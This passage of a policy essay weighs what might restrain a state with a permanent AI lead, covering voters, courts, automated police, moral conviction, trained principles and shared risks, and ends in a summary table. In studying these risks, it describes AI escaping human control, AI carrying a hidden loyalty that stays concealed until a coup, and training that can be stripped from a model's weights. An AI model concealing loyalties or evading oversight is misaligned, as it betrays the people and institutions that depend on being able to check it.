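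The conflict would be milder if states wanted different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a good society of a familiar kind and another that wants to create as much well-being as possible. The first group could have the whole Milky Way and the second the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A dominant state with enormous ambitions in space might likewise see little reason to interfere with life in other countries.

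### Voters, courts and companies

Some of a dominant state's own citizens might object to how it treated foreigners. But a government that sent robots abroad would not face the pressure that voters put on Truman to bring their relatives home. Patell and Guest already doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Many voters might not defend democracy at home either. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join a democratic AI project, the figure was 31 percent.

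Courts can protect foreigners even when foreign governments have no leverage. The Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 helped exporters worldwide. But those exporters benefited because they shared an interest with American importers, who had a right to sue and brought the case. People in a country that the United States wanted to disarm might find no American with both the same interest and a right to sue.

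Companies that want foreign customers share an interest with foreigners. They would probably lobby against a plan to cut off half the world, unless the government had taken them over or they earned nearly all their money at home.

These groups might also have very little time to act. Shulman points out that within a single term of office, AI could change an economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He compares this to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today because the next election had not arrived. The government might already have used its advantage by the time voters could judge what it had done.

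### When machines replace the officials

Officials and soldiers can restrain a government by refusing its orders. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if AI did their jobs, protecting a democratic constitution would depend on the machines' loyalties. The machines would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. They would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, or a leader could reprogram any that refused an order.

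Automated police could obey only the president, or they could answer to a parliament or the voters as well. Shulman expects such arrangements to be very hard to change once machines enforce them, so a great deal would depend on who designed them. A group that had seized power would probably have the police obey only its own leader.

Even machines that never broke their own country's law might offer foreigners little protection. A robot army that refused to arrest the opposition because the constitution forbade it could still invade another country if the legislature had approved the war. Automation could therefore preserve democracy at home while removing the human reluctance that has sometimes protected people abroad.

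### Conviction and legitimacy

Strong states have sometimes spent a lot of money on a moral aim. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, and its navy then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading, though no foreign power had forced it to. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year.

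But Britain showed little restraint in the campaign. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors to seize and burn slave ships. Few people today would say Britain should have respected Brazil's sovereignty more. A dominant state that felt equally sure of its values could treat them as a reason to overrule everyone else, and it might be wrong about them.

A government that was unsure of its values would have a moral reason to leave others alone. Moorhouse argues that people who do not know which moral view is right should prefer a world with several kinds of society to one that stakes everything on a single view, because different societies can learn from one another and people can leave a bad one. This reason would apply even if the government's lead were complete, since it does not depend on who might win. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people generally do not act as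 if they were profoundly ignorant about morality, and a government that had just won a contest for world dominance might feel less doubt than ever.

Some convictions also depend on outside pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious practice until the US government pressed it to stop. The church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People whose values seem strange to others have reason to conform, because conforming makes it easier to trade and cooperate. A dominant state would not have this reason. Its leaders might sincerely believe in respecting other countries when it became dominant, but their successors might gradually lose that belief because ignoring it had no consequences for them.

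Legitimacy would also lose much of its practical value. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state wants other states to see its rule as legitimate because they will then cooperate with it. A state that did not need their cooperation might still want their respect, which it could not get by force. It could make foreigners praise it, but its leaders would know the praise was coerced. How much this mattered would depend on the leaders' characters.

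Developers could also train the AI to respect other countries. Patell and Guest discuss adding the principle of sovereignty to the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter, and an AI that held to it would refuse to help destroy another state.

Such principles are not yet reliable. Training sometimes fails to produce the behavior developers want, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo some kinds of training. An AI that would never plan an invasion might still help invent a technology that made one easy, or help build a successor without its principles. If developers made the principles impossible to remove, they would have trouble correcting an AI whose values turned out badly. Trained principles would therefore restrain a dominant state mainly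 while its government wanted to keep them.

### Dangers that a leader cannot handle alone

An AI that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this shared danger can lead even selfish states to pause. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which conducted the poll, has called for such a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. Fear of AI might therefore restrain a government even if its voters cared little about foreigners.

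A dominant state could still be unsure whether its own AI was loyal. Shulman notes that a rogue AI and an AI with a secret loyalty to one faction pose similar problems, because either might behave perfectly until an unusual moment such as a coup. Looking for hidden flaws is easier with help. He observes that intelligence agencies find many unknown software weaknesses, but not all the same ones. If three independent teams each had a 60 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one of them would find it.

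Foreign experts could be especially useful for checking whether AI is disloyal, since an American faction planning a coup would have less influence over them than over Americans. A government that feared such a coup would have reason to let some of them in, and to treat their countries well enough that they would help honestly. A faction that had already taken control would want to keep them out. The government might also keep them out if it worried more about foreign spies than about disloyal AI.

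The leader would also want help against misuse of AI abroad, such as the design of a new disease. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks much better monitoring could have identified the virus sooner. He adds that local officials may have played down the outbreak to avoid blame. Even with its own sensors in every foreign city, a dominant state would hear about a strange illness sooner if doctors and officials there wanted to report it.

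This motive could last only as long as the danger did. If the leading state learned to build AI it could trust and to stop any disease within days, it would need much less help from others. If it concluded too early that it had reached that point, it would give up help it still needed.

In the table, a lead is complete if the leader has good reason to think it is permanent. The last column covers the case where such a lead fades anyway.

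| Incentive | What it depends on | Before the lead is secure | While the lead is complete | If the lead fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will win | Fairly even odds, and less value in each extra unit of resources | Strong | Absent | Strong again |
| Fear of setting a precedent | A coalition that could split | Moderate | Weak for a single state | Moderate |
| Cheap generosity | Enormous growth and some concern for foreigners | Weak, because aid is still expensive | Possibly strong for money and goods, but weak for status, security and space | Possible while the state stays rich |
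| Domestic politics | Voters, courts, companies and officials whom the government cannot ignore | Moderate | Weak if machines replace the officials | Moderate if the institutions have survived |
| Moral conviction | Who governs and what they believe | Uncertain | Uncertain, with no outside pressure to support it | Uncertain, but with practical reasons to support it |
| Principles trained into AI | Reliable training that nobody undoes | Weak with present methods | Lasts while the government wants it to | Same as during the lead |
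| Shared danger | Risks that the leader cannot control alone | Strong | Lasts until the leader can control them | Strong, since more states would have powerful AI |
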